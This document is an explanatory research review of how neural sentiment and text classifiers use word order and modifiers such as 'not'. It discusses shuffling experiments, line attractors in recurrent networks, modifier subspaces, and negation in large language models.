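*CausalSent: Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet* (Frees and Pollack, 2025) is an attempt to measure how much of a word's association with sentiment comes from the word itself. In the IMDB data, reviews containing "love" have an 18.4 per cent higher chance of being positive. But "love" is also common in plot summaries and titles. One of the paper's examples is a negative review that mentions "the girl he loves" and calls someone an awful actor.

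They compare a model's predictions for the same review with and without "love", adding the word at the beginning or masking it where it occurs. A second output of the model estimates how strongly the rest of the review is connected with the presence of "love", and they use this to correct the comparison. They estimate that "love" raises the probability of a positive label by 2.9 per cent, less than a sixth of the raw association.

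The estimate of 2.9 per cent is uncertain. Estimates ranged from 2.3 to 3.4 per cent, but this range reflects only different settings of one training penalty. Frees and Pollack also tested the method on artificial words with known effects of 25 or 50 per cent in either direction. With the training procedure later used for "love", the average errors were between about 5 and 13 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. The method also assumes that similar reviews exist with and without the word, which they say is not true of long texts, and the same model gave poor estimates on a second dataset. The true effect of "love" could therefore be zero or several times the estimate. It is probably still well below 18.4 per cent, so a classifier that gave "love" its full raw association would be counting evidence that comes from other words in the review.

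## How much does word order matter?

Word order matters very little when a network classifies texts by topic. In sentiment classification, it determines the label of a few per cent of long reviews and a larger share of single sentences, which have fewer other words to offset a misread phrase.

### Why a running total ignores order

Suppose that a word always causes the same deflection, whatever the hidden state is when the word arrives. Write d(x) for the deflection of the word with embedding x. The state after T words is then:

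`h_T = h_0 + d(x_1) + d(x_2) + … + d(x_T)`

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so every arrangement of the same words leads to the same final state and the same class. With the invented deflections from the news example, "the football club profits" and "profits club football the" both end at (1.42, 1.29).

For word order not to matter, a word must shift the network's hidden state in the same way whatever the current state is. Aitken and colleagues found this roughly true in the plane of their three-class news network. The shift must also persist as the network reads later words. In the linear approximation, the final state is a sum with one term per word, but each term depends on the word's distance from the end of the text. Order drops out completely only if the lasting part of each shift has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 and the temporary parts don't affect the logits.

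When the eigenvalue is near 1, word order usually doesn't change the prediction. For example, suppose a 175-word review has six positive words and four negative ones, each worth one unit, and the rest are neutral. With an eigenvalue of exactly 1, earlier words don't fade and the score is +2 in any order. The worst order for a positive prediction has the six positive words at the start and the four negative words at the end. In that order, an eigenvalue of 0.999 still gives a score of about +1.1, so the prediction stays positive even though the hidden state has changed. An eigenvalue of 0.99 gives about −2.9, which flips the prediction.

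Uniform deflections are sufficient for order not to matter, but they aren't necessary. Consider a network whose state is a single number, with this update rule:

`h_t = tanh(artanh(h_{t−1}) + x_t)`

Suppose a network's state starts at 0, and a word with input x changes the state from h to tanh(artanh(h) + x). The word "good", with x = 1, moves the state by 0.76 if the state is 0 but by only 0.20 if it is already 0.76. Order still has no effect on the final state, which is the tanh of the sum of the inputs because artanh undoes tanh. Aitken and colleagues' simplest star-rating language may be a case of this kind. The deflections of its words, or the changes they cause in the state, depended strongly on the state. But the correct rating depended only on how often "good" and "bad" occurred, so a network that gets these ratings right must give the same rating to every arrangement of a phrase.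 Plots of deflections can suggest whether order matters, but they can't replace a direct test.

### Three tests of word order

One test is to shuffle the words of the test texts and see whether a trained classifier changes its predictions. If it doesn't, its predictions on those texts did not depend on word order. A change is harder to interpret, because shuffling both removes information and creates misleading phrases. For example, a "not" that belonged to "bad" may end up in front of "great". A network that has learned to treat "not great" as a complaint will then make a mistake that a bag-of-words model can't make.

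Researchers can also shuffle the training texts and test the network on normal ones. This measures how much of the task a network can learn from the words alone, so the result is more informative about the task than about any particular network. Some order survives the shuffling, though. In a random shuffle of n different words, a given pair of neighbours has a 1/n chance of staying together in the right order, which is 1 per cent for a review of a hundred words but 17 per cent for a sentence of six.

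The third test compares a network with a bag-of-words model, which can't use word order. But the two also differ in other ways. The network may start from better embeddings, or it may fit accidental features of a small training set. So equal accuracy doesn't prove that the network ignores order, and a gap in accuracy may have another cause.

### Recurrent networks on reviews

Maheswaranathan and colleagues gave these accuracies for two-class sentiment in 2019, in per cent:

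| Dataset | Bag of words | Simple recurrent network | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.37 | 92.96 | 95.84 | 95.05 |
| IMDB | 88.53 | 87.08 | 86.86 | 86.93 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 79.74 | 78.09 | 80.25 | 80.09 |

The GRU made 37 per cent fewer errors than the bag-of-words model on Yelp, but the bag-of-words model beat every recurrent network on IMDB. On the Treebank, the GRU led by half a point, or about nine sentences if the test set was the usual 1,821.

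A year later, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo reported a different ranking on IMDB, with 89.47 per cent for the bag-of-words model, 89.63 for the GRU and 91.59 for the LSTM. The LSTM had gone from 1.6 points behind the bag-of-words model to 2.1 points ahead, so the ranking on IMDB seems to depend on the details of training. The gated networks had a clearer lead on Yelp, possibly because that collection was ten times as large. A network needs many examples to learn what phrases mean, and any particular phrase is much rarer than the words in it.

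Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also shuffled the Yelp test reviews. The GRU lost about 4 points and the other gated networks lost a similar amount, while the simple recurrent network was as accurate as before. The GRU's lead over the bag-of-words model was 2.3 points in that study, so losing the benefit of word order would explain only that much of its loss. The rest probably came from misleading phrases created by the shuffling, because the GRU had learned to let words such as "not" change the effect of the words after them.

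A word's position in the review accounts for little of the 4-point loss in accuracy. The GRU gave extra weight to words at both ends of a review. The first words counted more because its starting state lay far from the line attractor, contrary to the linear formula's assumption. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the part of the starting state responsible for this, test accuracy fell by 0.17 points, or 68 reviews. Adding 50 empty tokens to the end of each review let the temporary part of the last words' effect fade, and lowered accuracy by 0.05 points, or 20 reviews. Most of the loss must therefore come from how nearby words combine.

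The strength of the penalty on large parameters also affects how much a network uses word order. Aitken and colleagues trained networks on five-star Yelp and Amazon reviews with a range of penalties. With the weakest penalties, the networks beat bag-of-words models and lost accuracy on shuffled reviews. As the penalty rose, the networks became equally accurate on shuffled and normal reviews, and this happened before the plane of hidden states collapsed to a line. Sensitivity to order may disappear first because handling phrases takes extra parameters but improves only a small share of predictions, so the penalty soon outweighs the benefit.

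In the earlier results on star ratings, the networks with the clearest planes had stronger penalties than the ones that used word order, so part of their simplicity came from how Aitken and colleagues trained them. However, position in a plane still nearly determined the rating in the weakly penalized networks, so these networks seem to have kept the running total and added a way of handling phrases.

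### Topics and opinions

The shuffling results of Aitken and colleagues are for reviews, but an earlier experiment had tested topics directly. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Baseline Needs More Love*, trained one LSTM on normal texts and another on shuffled texts, then tested both on normal texts:

| Training texts | Yahoo topics | Yelp, two classes | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 72.78 | 95.11 | 78.02 |
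| Shuffled | 72.89 | 93.49 | 77.68 |

The Yahoo task is to sort questions and answers into ten topics, and the SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Shuffling the words made practically no difference on either task, but it raised the error rate on Yelp from 4.9 to 6.5 per cent.

The paper includes a negative review that the LSTM misclassified only when it was trained on shuffled text. The review praises the friendly staff and the selection of vegetarian dishes, then says that the food is "just okay, not great". Most of its evaluative words are positive, so a running total of them comes out positive. A positive review with the same problem describes a shop that is "small" but sells specialties that are "difficult to find" elsewhere in Pittsburgh.

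Negation is less likely to change a text's topic than its sentiment. Adding "not" to "good" changes the opinion, but a story that says a player will "not" return to football is still about sports. A long text also tends to contain several words that indicate the same topic, so there is plenty of evidence even if the network misinterprets a phrase.

The benefit of adding word pairs differs between tasks in the same way. Shen and colleagues quote published results for fastText, which averages embeddings, with and without an extra embedding for each pair of neighbouring words. Adding the pairs raised accuracy by 0.3 points on Yahoo topics, 1.0 on AG News, 1.9 on two-class Yelp and 3.5 on five-star Yelp. Predicting a review's exact star rating seems to depend more on phrases than telling good reviews from bad ones does.

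Exact word order may not be necessary even for reviews. Shen and colleagues built several classifiers by combining word embeddings with simple fixed operations. Their best order-free version, which used both the average and the maximum of each embedding entry, scored 93.76 per cent on two-class Yelp. Another version averaged the embeddings within each short window of consecutive words, then took the maximum over all windows. It scored 95.81 per cent, slightly better than a 29-layer convolutional network, which detects patterns in neighbouring words. Averaging erases the order inside each window, so "not good" and "good not" have the same average, but the windows add information about which words are close together.

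Order-free models fell further behind on single sentences. On the two-class Treebank, the best order-free model scored 84.3 per cent and a convolutional network scored 88.1. The gap depends on the task as well as the length of the text, since it was 1.8 points for sorting questions by type and 0.4 for separating subjective from objective sentences.

Shen and colleagues also tested the windows on Chinese news written in pinyin, which spells Chinese words in Latin letters. Accuracy rose from 91.3 to 96.2 per cent, even though word order usually helps little in news classification. The researchers conclude that Chinese is more sensitive to local order than English. But the spelling could explain the gain instead, because many different Chinese words look alike in pinyin and only the surrounding words distinguish them.

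### Transformers on shuffled sentences

A transformer receives all the words of a text at once, together with information about their positions. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested whether transformers use that information when they classify. They fine-tuned three related pretrained models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. For each task, they kept only examples that the model classified correctly, with equal numbers from both classes, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. Accuracy on the shuffled examples would be 100 per cent if no prediction changed, and 50 per cent if the model were guessing.

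| Task | Single words shuffled | Three-word blocks shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA: is the sentence acceptable English? | 50.69 | 56.36 | 71.75 |
| RTE: does the text imply the sentence? | 75.69 | 85.18 | 85.86 |
| QQP: are the two questions duplicates? | 83.19 | 89.04 | 86.90 |
| MRPC: do the two sentences mean the same? | 83.89 | 89.38 | 96.51 |
| SST-2: is the review sentence positive? | 84.04 | 90.56 | 97.78 |
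| QNLI: does the passage answer the question? | 89.42 | 95.32 | 94.31 |

On SST-2, the two-class version of the Treebank, the models were 84.04 per cent accurate with the words shuffled. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so shuffling took them about a third of the way from perfect accuracy to guessing. Their average confidence barely fell, from 0.99 to 0.96.

The result for CoLA is different because shuffling usually makes a sentence unacceptable English, and a good model should then change its answer from "acceptable" to "unacceptable". Half the examples were unacceptable before shuffling, so a model that rejects everything scores 50 per cent. The same three pretrained models can therefore detect scrambled order very well when their task requires it.

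To find out what the sentiment models used instead, Pham and colleagues applied LIME, a method that hides random subsets of words and estimates how much each word contributes to the prediction. They took the sentences that RoBERTa classified correctly in all of five random shuffles and looked up the most important word of each in a dictionary of positive and negative words. All the sentences whose top word was positive were themselves positive, and 94.4 per cent of those whose top word was negative were negative. In one example, shuffling the words "the film 's performances are thrilling" in three different ways did not lower the model's confidence.

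Pham and colleagues conclude that a single word is enough to predict the label of at least 60 per cent of the SST-2 sentences, but their direct evidence covers roughly 37 per cent. About 65 per cent of the sentences kept their predicted label through all five shuffles, and about 57 per cent of the top words in those sentences were in the dictionary. The larger figure assumes that the other top words predict the label equally well. The selection also favours the result, since sentences that keep their label through five shuffles are the ones most likely to have a single decisive word.

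In most tasks, a word's contribution stayed about the same when its neighbours changed. After shuffling, a word's average importance changed by only about 0.008 on four of the six tasks, but fell by 0.036 on CoLA and 0.019 on RTE. This resembles the uniform deflections in recurrent networks, although LIME measures a word's effect on the output rather than on a hidden state.

Making RoBERTa more sensitive to word order did not improve its sentiment classification. Pham and colleagues first trained the model to recognize sentences in which two words had been swapped, then fine-tuned it on each task as before. After this extra training, shuffling the words left 77 per cent of its correct SST-2 predictions unchanged, down from 84 per cent, but accuracy on unshuffled sentences also fell slightly, from 94.50 to 94.22 per cent. On RTE, where order matters more, accuracy rose from 72.20 to 73.21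 per cent.

Taware, Varat and colleagues (2021), in *ShufText*, compared older and newer networks on the same data. They trained a convolutional network and an LSTM from scratch, and fine-tuned BERT and ULMFiT, an LSTM that had first learned to predict words in a large body of text. The second task, TREC-6, sorts questions into six types, such as questions about places, people or numbers. "Unchanged" is the share of correct predictions that stayed the same after shuffling:

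| Network | SST-2 accuracy | TREC-6 accuracy | SST-2 unchanged | TREC-6 unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 79.5 | 84.8 | 93.3 | 85.8 |
| LSTM | 80.3 | 82.6 | 92.2 | 94.2 |
| ULMFiT | 85.8 | 93.0 | 83.4 | 71.2 |
| BERT | 92.5 | 95.0 | 83.0 | 66.5 |

The more accurate networks were also more sensitive to order. Multiplying each accuracy by the unchanged share gives the percentage of all test sentences that a network classified correctly both before and after shuffling. On SST-2, the LSTM classified 74 per cent correctly both times and BERT 77 per cent, so BERT's lead shrinks from 12 points to 3. On TREC-6, the figures are 78 per cent for the LSTM and only 63 per cent for BERT. Much of BERT's advantage over the simpler LSTM therefore disappears when the words are out of order, though some of the loss may again come from misleading phrases.

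BERT's lower score on TREC-6 may partly reflect the dataset's larger number of classes. A model that guessed would agree with its earlier answer about half the time with two classes but only about a sixth of the time with six. Allowing for this, shuffling takes BERT 34 per cent of the way to guessing on SST-2 and 40 per cent on TREC-6. The difference is modest, so question types may not depend much more on word order than sentiment does.

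Taware and colleagues then added shuffled sentences to the training data as a separate class. BERT recognized 98 per cent of the shuffled SST-2 sentences, while the LSTM recognized only 33 per cent. Before this training, BERT had given most shuffled sentences their original label with high confidence. BERT could easily learn to detect shuffling, but the original task had not required it.

### Models pretrained on shuffled text

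Transformers learn most of what they represent about language during pretraining, so shuffling only the texts for the final task leaves that knowledge in place. In 2021 Sinha and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa on sentences whose words had been shuffled. After fine-tuning on normal text, the model was only slightly worse on GLUE than one with ordinary pretraining. This seemed to show that word order contributes little even to pretraining.

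In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) replied that the shuffled models had learned about word order. They trained a linear classifier to predict, from a model's vectors for two words, which word came first in a normal sentence. It was right about 81 per cent of the time with the ordinary model and between 65 and 72 per cent with the shuffled one. With a model that had no position information, it did little better than guessing.

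Part of the explanation is that RoBERTa splits rare words into pieces, and Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before this step. The pieces of each word therefore stayed together in the right order, so the model learned to use positions. Short sentences also keep some of their original adjacent word pairs by chance, as the 1/n rule predicts. Even when Ravishankar and colleagues shuffled the pieces themselves, a faint signal remained because short and long sentences tend to contain different words.

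They also showed that GLUE is a lenient test. Shuffled pretraining lowered scores by an average of 3.3 points there, but by 8.1 points on a group of harder tasks that depend more on context. One of these tasks is to identify what a pronoun refers to. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader can't tell from the words alone who failed to convince whom.

The reply weakens the claim that pretraining needs no word order, but it affects the topic results much less. Shen and colleagues' LSTM learned its task from shuffled texts and had no language-model pretraining from which it could have learned about order. Yahoo texts average about a hundred words, so few neighbouring pairs would survive a shuffle of the whole text. The small loss on SNLI is less certain evidence because its paired sentences average only 11 and 6 words, so more neighbouring pairs could survive.

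### Evidence from 2026

Simple word statistics still achieve most of the accuracy of newer classifiers on familiar data. *Baszta*, a study of a Polish safety classifier, reports a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores over five categories of harmful text) of 0.868 for logistic regression and 0.911 for the transformer. The 4.3-point gap reflects what the transformer gained from longer contexts and pretraining. It doesn't measure the full value of word order, because the logistic regression also had some information about local order from word pairs and character fragments.

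On 520 new prompts written to get harmful answers from chatbots, the scores fell to 0.462 and 0.496. Each model dropped about 40 points, roughly ten times the gap between the two models. These averages are imprecise because one of the five categories had only four positive examples in the test data, but the transformer's ability to use context clearly did not prevent this drop.

Sentence order can matter as well. *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being* (2026) reports that, for classifiers of mental-health posts, rearranging the sentences within a post made no meaningful difference to performance on one kind of test set but significantly changed it on another. The same kind of model can appear sensitive or insensitive to order depending on the examples it has to tell apart.

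Experiments on large language models show that the importance of word order depends on the task. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models written reasoning for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and asked for the final answers. Accuracy was still between 62 and 90 per cent when the words of the reasoning were shuffled, but fell below 3 per cent when they were replaced with random words of similar frequency. The words were essential and their order much less so, as in topic classification, though finding an answer in a shuffled solution is a different task from solving the problem.

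Neighbouring pairs matter when the task is to restore the original order. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested whether models could recover scrambled expressions. Of the expressions they could explain well when unscrambled, the models recovered 18 per cent if no neighbouring pair had survived the scrambling, 29 per cent if one had and 40 per cent if two had.

Language models can also be very sensitive to the order of larger units. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) placed several instances with different labels in one prompt and varied their order. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst order. A model that only added up the evidence from each instance would have given the same answer for every order. Accuracy was generally highest when the instances with the majority label came first, and it often fell below chance when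 those instances came in the middle or at the end.

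## How do words such as "not" change the effect of the next word?

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) found that in a GRU trained on Yelp reviews, a word such as "not" moves the hidden state off the line attractor along which the network keeps its running total. The input Jacobian is different there, so the next word has a different effect on the total. The state drifts back to the line within about ten words, and later words then have their usual effect.

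Modifier words change the effect of the word that follows. Negators such as "not" and "never" weaken or reverse that effect, and intensifiers such as "extremely" strengthen it. The GRU handled both kinds correctly in short test reviews such as "This movie is not awesome. I don't like it."

### How a change of state can reverse a word

A small invented tanh network shows how this is possible. Its input for each word is a single number v, the word's valence. Two hidden-state entries receive v with weights 1.5 and −0.5, and the logit is the sum of all the entries. An entry's sensitivity to v is its weight multiplied by 1 − h², where h is the entry's value.

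On the line attractor both entries are near 0, so a word changes the logit by 1.5v − 0.5v = v. Suppose "not" raises the first entry to 0.95, where tanh is nearly flat and 1 − h² is about 0.1. The next word then changes the logit by 0.15v − 0.5v = −0.35v, which makes "good" mildly negative. A third entry that moves the opposite way can cancel the direct effect of "not" on the logit. "Good" becomes positive again once the first entry returns to 0.

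### A toy language with a negator and an intensifier

To study the mechanism in isolation, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained a GRU on an artificial language. Ordinary words had valences from −2 ("awful") to 2 ("awesome"). "Extremely" doubled the valence of the next word, and "not" reversed the sign of the next four. Each text was 50 random words long, and the GRU was trained to output the running total of the modified valences after every word. "Extremely good" therefore added 2, while "not the the good" subtracted 1.

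The trained GRU had a line attractor, and ordinary words moved the state along it. The modifier "extremely" moved the state away from the line for one step, and the other modifier, "not", did so for four steps.

Different eigenmodes of the recurrent Jacobian produced these two durations. The effect of "extremely" came from a mode that fades almost at once, and the effect of "not" came from a pair of modes that oscillate as they fade. Removing the fast-fading mode from the state after "extremely" eliminated the word's effect on "bad". Removing the oscillating pair did the same for "not", even with three filler words in between.

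The toy language is more an illustration than independent evidence. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo gave its modifiers different durations because they had already seen signs of such differences in the Yelp network. The toy GRU also received a correct answer at every word, whereas the Yelp network received only one label per review.

### Finding the modifiers in real reviews

Nobody had told the Yelp network which words were modifiers, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo searched for them. They started at a point h* on the line attractor, fed in one word, and compared the input Jacobian before and after:

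`ΔJ_inp = J_inp(after the word) − J_inp(at h*)`

They measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the Jacobian, using the Frobenius norm of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Most words changed the Jacobian very little, and a few changed it a lot. They counted words above 0.1 as modifiers, and they say this threshold is arbitrary but that the choice made little difference.

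The list included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", as expected, but also "zero", "two", "poisoning" and "worst". The number words make sense in Yelp reviews, where "zero stars" and "five stars" are opposite ratings. "Worst" is harder to explain. The norm counts every change in the Jacobian equally, including changes that don't affect the logit, so a high value doesn't prove that a word alters the meaning of its neighbors. The search also used the same h* throughout, so it doesn't show whether "not" works the same way late in a very positive review.

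### What "not" does to "awful"

To measure the effect on the logit, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo defined a modifier's barcode. For a following word with embedding x, the barcode is:

`w · (ΔJ_inp x)`

Here w is the readout vector. The barcode is the amount by which the modifier changes the following word's immediate effect on the logit.

Take a review classifier with the readout vector (1, −1) and, on the line, the input Jacobian from the "football" example, with the rows (0.6, 0.2) and (−0.5, −0.3). Let "awful" have the embedding (−2, −1). Its usual push is (−1.4, 1.3), which lowers the logit by 2.7. Suppose that "not" changes the Jacobian by a matrix with the rows (−0.4, −0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). Then:

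```
−0.4 × (−2) − 0.3 × (−1) =  1.1
 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × (−1) = −1.4
```

The barcode value is 1.1 + 1.4 = 2.5. The table adds "awesome", with the embedding (1, 3):

| Word | Usual effect | Barcode of "not" | Effect after "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| awful | −2.7 | +2.5 | −0.2 |
| awesome | +2.6 | −3.5 | −0.9 |

"Not awful" is close to neutral, while "not awesome" is mildly negative. Multiplying the next word's sentiment by a fixed number can't capture both effects, because "not" nearly cancels "awful" but reverses "awesome".

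In the real GRU, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo computed barcodes over the 100 most positive and 100 most negative words. The barcode of "the" was close to zero throughout. "Extremely" made positive words more positive and negative words more negative, and "not" did the opposite, by amounts that varied from word to word.

Human readers also treat "not awful" as something short of praise. For *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017), Kiritchenko and Mohammad had people compare words and phrases, and converted the answers into scores from −1 to 1. On average, a negator lowered a positive word's score by 0.926 and raised a negative word's score by 0.791. "Severe" has a score of −0.833, so an average negator would bring it to about −0.04, whereas reversing the sign would give +0.833. A fixed shift didn't fit the ratings either, because the size of the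 shift depended on both the word and the negator. For example, "will not be" shifted scores by 0.41 more than "never". A network that learns a separate change for each word can match such ratings better than a fixed rule.

People, however, seem to process negated adjectives in two stages. Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024), in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, tracked the mouse cursors of 78 people as they rated phrases such as "not bad" on a scale. The cursor first moved toward the adjective's side of the scale, about half a second after the adjective appeared, and turned toward the opposite side from about 0.7 seconds. It never went as far that way as it did for the opposite adjective alone. The GRU has no such first stage, because "not" has already changed its Jacobian by the time "bad" arrives.

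### Two dimensions for all the modifiers

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo collected the states that modifier words produced, removed the part of each state along the line attractor, and applied PCA to the rest. Two principal components accounted for 96.2 per cent of the variance. These components define a plane, the modifier subspace, with negators on one side and intensifiers on the other.

An ordinary PCA of the hidden states would not have revealed the plane, because the state stays near the line attractor for most of a review and its brief departures after modifiers contribute little to the total variance.

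The displacement faded with an average time constant of 2.6 tokens along the first component and 4.3 along the second. The share left after k further tokens is e^(−k/τ):

| Further tokens | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 79% |
| 3 | 32% | 50% |
| 5 | 15% | 31% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% |

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo write in one place that modifiers affect "tens of tokens" and in another that they affect a few words. The time constants they report support the shorter range.

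The two components had broadly similar barcodes, but "stars" responded strongly only to the first. "Zero" and "five" moved the state only along the first component. This fits how they are used, since a number normally applies to the next word, while "not" may have to modify a word that comes after "a very".

The changes in the Jacobian were as orderly as the displacements. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo approximated them with a bilinear model:

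`J_inp(h) ≈ J_inp(h*) + Σ_p [m_p · (h − h*)] A_p`

Each direction m_p measures how far the state has moved from the line in one respect, and the fixed matrix A_p gives the resulting change in the Jacobian. One such term captured 83 per cent of the variation in the Jacobian across the modifier words, two captured 96 per cent and three 98 per cent. With a single term, displacements in opposite directions produce opposite changes, which fits the positions of negators and intensifiers on opposite sides of the plane. The model also explains why a modifier's effect wears off, because the term in brackets shrinks as the state returns to h*. These percentages describe the modifier words used to fit the model and don't test the formula on new ones.

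### Removing the modifier subspace

To test whether the network needs these excursions, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo took the hidden state after every word and deleted the part that lay in the modifier subspace, here defined by three components instead of two. The GRU still added up positive and negative words, but "not" and "extremely" no longer had any effect in the short test reviews. Accuracy on the Yelp test set fell by roughly 4 points, about as much as when they shuffled the words. Deleting a random three-dimensional subspace made almost no difference.

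The random subspace is a weak control because three random directions out of hundreds contain very little of the state's movement, so deleting them would be harmless in almost any network. A fairer comparison would delete three directions that are unrelated to modifiers but along which the state moves just as much.

The loss is large enough to put the GRU below the bag-of-words model. Misleading phrases can explain such a result for shuffled reviews, but here the words were in their normal order. This is probably because the GRU learned its responses to single words together with its handling of modifiers, so those responses did not have to allow for phrases such as "not recommend", as the word weights in a bag-of-words model must. The deletion may also have damaged something besides the handling of modifiers.

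LSTMs and UGRNNs handled modifiers much as the GRU did. The simple recurrent network had no clear modifier subspace, and its response to "awesome" hardly changed after "not" or "extremely". A simple network could in theory use the same mechanism, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that such networks are too hard to train.

### Extra weight at the beginning and end

The modifier subspace also explains why the first words of a review count for more. The GRU's starting state, which it learns during training, has a barcode much like that of "extremely", so the GRU processes the start of every review as if it followed an intensifier. The last words also count for more, without any change in the Jacobian, because the review ends before their temporary effects can fade.

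Removing the beginning effect lowered accuracy by 0.23 points on training reviews and 0.17 points on test reviews. Removing the end effect lowered it by 0.2 points on training reviews but only 0.05 points on test reviews, so most of the end effect's benefit didn't carry over to new reviews. That 0.05-point drop is 20 reviews out of about 40,000 and could be chance.

### Rebuilding the mechanism in a bag-of-words model

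If this account is right, a bag-of-words model with decaying modifiers should do nearly as well as the GRU. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo built several such models with 400 modifier words. After a modifier, the weight of a later word becomes:

`β + strength × e^(−distance/τ) × β_mod`

The first term, β, is the word's ordinary weight. The model learns a strength and a time constant τ for each modifier. In the simpler version, β_mod equals β, so "not" multiplies the weights of all words at a given distance by the same factor. In the fuller version, the model learns a separate β_mod for each word.

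The numbers for "not awful" fit this formula. If "awful" has β = −2.7 and β_mod = −2.5, and the strength, including the decay over one word, is −1 for "not" and 0.4 for "extremely", then the effect of "awful" is −0.2 after "not" and −3.7 after "extremely".

The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57 | 89.47 |
| with beginning and end effects, β_mod = β | 93.99 | 89.57 |
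| with beginning and end effects, separate β_mod | 94.37 | 89.60 |
| with modifier words, β_mod = β | 94.76 | 89.90 |
| with modifier words, separate β_mod | 95.40 | 90.68 |
| with modifier words and both ends, separate β_mod | 95.63 | 90.75 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 89.63 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 91.59 |

On Yelp, the fullest model closed 91 per cent of the gap between the bag-of-words model and the GRU. Modifiers that scale every word equally closed about half of it, so the separate weights matter. Once the model had modifier words, beginning and end effects added only 0.23 points. The GRU lost a similar amount, 0.22 points in total, when Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed its beginning and end effects.

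The fullest model has three lists of β_mod weights, one for each term of the bilinear model. But in the published formula, a modifier has the same strength and time constant for all three lists, so they could be summed into one. If the program followed the formula, the model needed only one extra weight per word to account for modifiers.

On IMDB the model beat the GRU by 1.1 points but closed only 60 per cent of the gap to the LSTM. The LSTM may do better because it uses something that decaying modifiers don't capture, or because it learned better weights for single words.

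The Yelp result shows that a model with short-range modifiers can be nearly as accurate as the GRU. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo didn't compare the two models' predictions review by review, so the models may get different reviews right. Other simple additions, such as fastText's embeddings for word pairs, improve accuracy about as much. The evidence that the GRU itself uses modifiers whose effects decay comes from the Jacobians and the deletion experiment.

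### Long sentences and irony

The effect of a modifier that fades with distance doesn't depend on grammar. In "I don't think that anyone who saw this film would call it good", ten words separate "don't" from "good". By then only 2 per cent of the displacement would remain along the first component and 10 per cent along the second, so the network would treat "good" as praise. It could make the opposite mistake in "not cheap but delicious", where some of the effect of "not" would remain at "delicious". The network could avoid this if the word "but" pushed the state back to the line, though Maheswaranathan and Sussillo don't report testing that.

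A network that reads only from left to right can't use a modifier to change how it processes an earlier word. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo predict that a network that also reads backwards would have modifiers that do this, such as the ending "-less" in "soulless".

Irony often involves no modifier. *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?* (Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) compared human ratings of text from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with the judgments of GPT-4o, a 2024 language model. One review said that a film "aims for the toilet and scores a direct hit". The human raters found this very negative, but GPT-4o called it positive.

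The researchers examined 457 cases where the model and the raters reached opposite verdicts. Thirty involved sarcasm, 72 combined contradictory words, as in "worthy and devastating", and only six involved double negation. These counts cover only selected disagreements, so they don't show how often each problem occurs in reviews. The human ratings weren't always right either, since the researchers sided with GPT-4o in 203 of the cases.

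### Negation in large language models

A transformer can revise its vector for a word from layer to layer, though it has no state that relaxes from one word to the next. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a direction in the internal vectors of GPT-2 small that separates positive from negative words. In phrases such as "never fail" and "don't doubt", the negated word started on the negative side and usually crossed to the positive side by the tenth layer. This happened in 26 of 27 examples with one method of finding the direction, and in 78 to 100 per cent with the others. They did not identify which parts of the model caused the change.

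More recent work has looked for those parts, using factual questions and translation instead of sentiment. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In Llama 3.1 8B, information about "not" had reached the position of the negated word by the fourth layer. Attention in the middle layers then promoted words that fit the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas", in over 80 per cent of the examples, and suppressed words related to the negated concept in over 30 per cent. A two-class sentiment network with a single logit doesn't need both operations, because less evidence for "negative" is the same as more evidence for "positive".

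The counterpart of the modifier subspace may be a single direction. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between a model's internal vectors for sentences with and without "not", and added this average to the vectors of other sentences while the model translated them. For English sentences, adding it made Gemma 3 12B insert a negation in 99 per cent of translations, and subtracting it removed an existing negation in 95 per cent. The English direction also worked on French, Vietnamese and Chinese sentences, though less reliably in some of the six models.

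These mechanisms are often too weak to change the model's answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right answer the higher score on 95 per cent of Zhou and colleagues' ordinary prompts but on only about 50 per cent of the negated ones, the same as guessing between the two candidate answers. Yet negation moved the scores in the right direction in 97 per cent of cases. Attention in the later layers favored the answer to the prompt without "not", and switching it off raised accuracy on the negated prompts to 68 per cent.

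In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in current models. They asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" after the model had correctly answered the version without "not". GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40 per cent. The open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident of it. In the worked example above, "not awful" has the same problem, because a shift of 2.5 does not quite cancel an effect of −2.7.

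## Do transformers and large language models encode class-indicative words in the same way?

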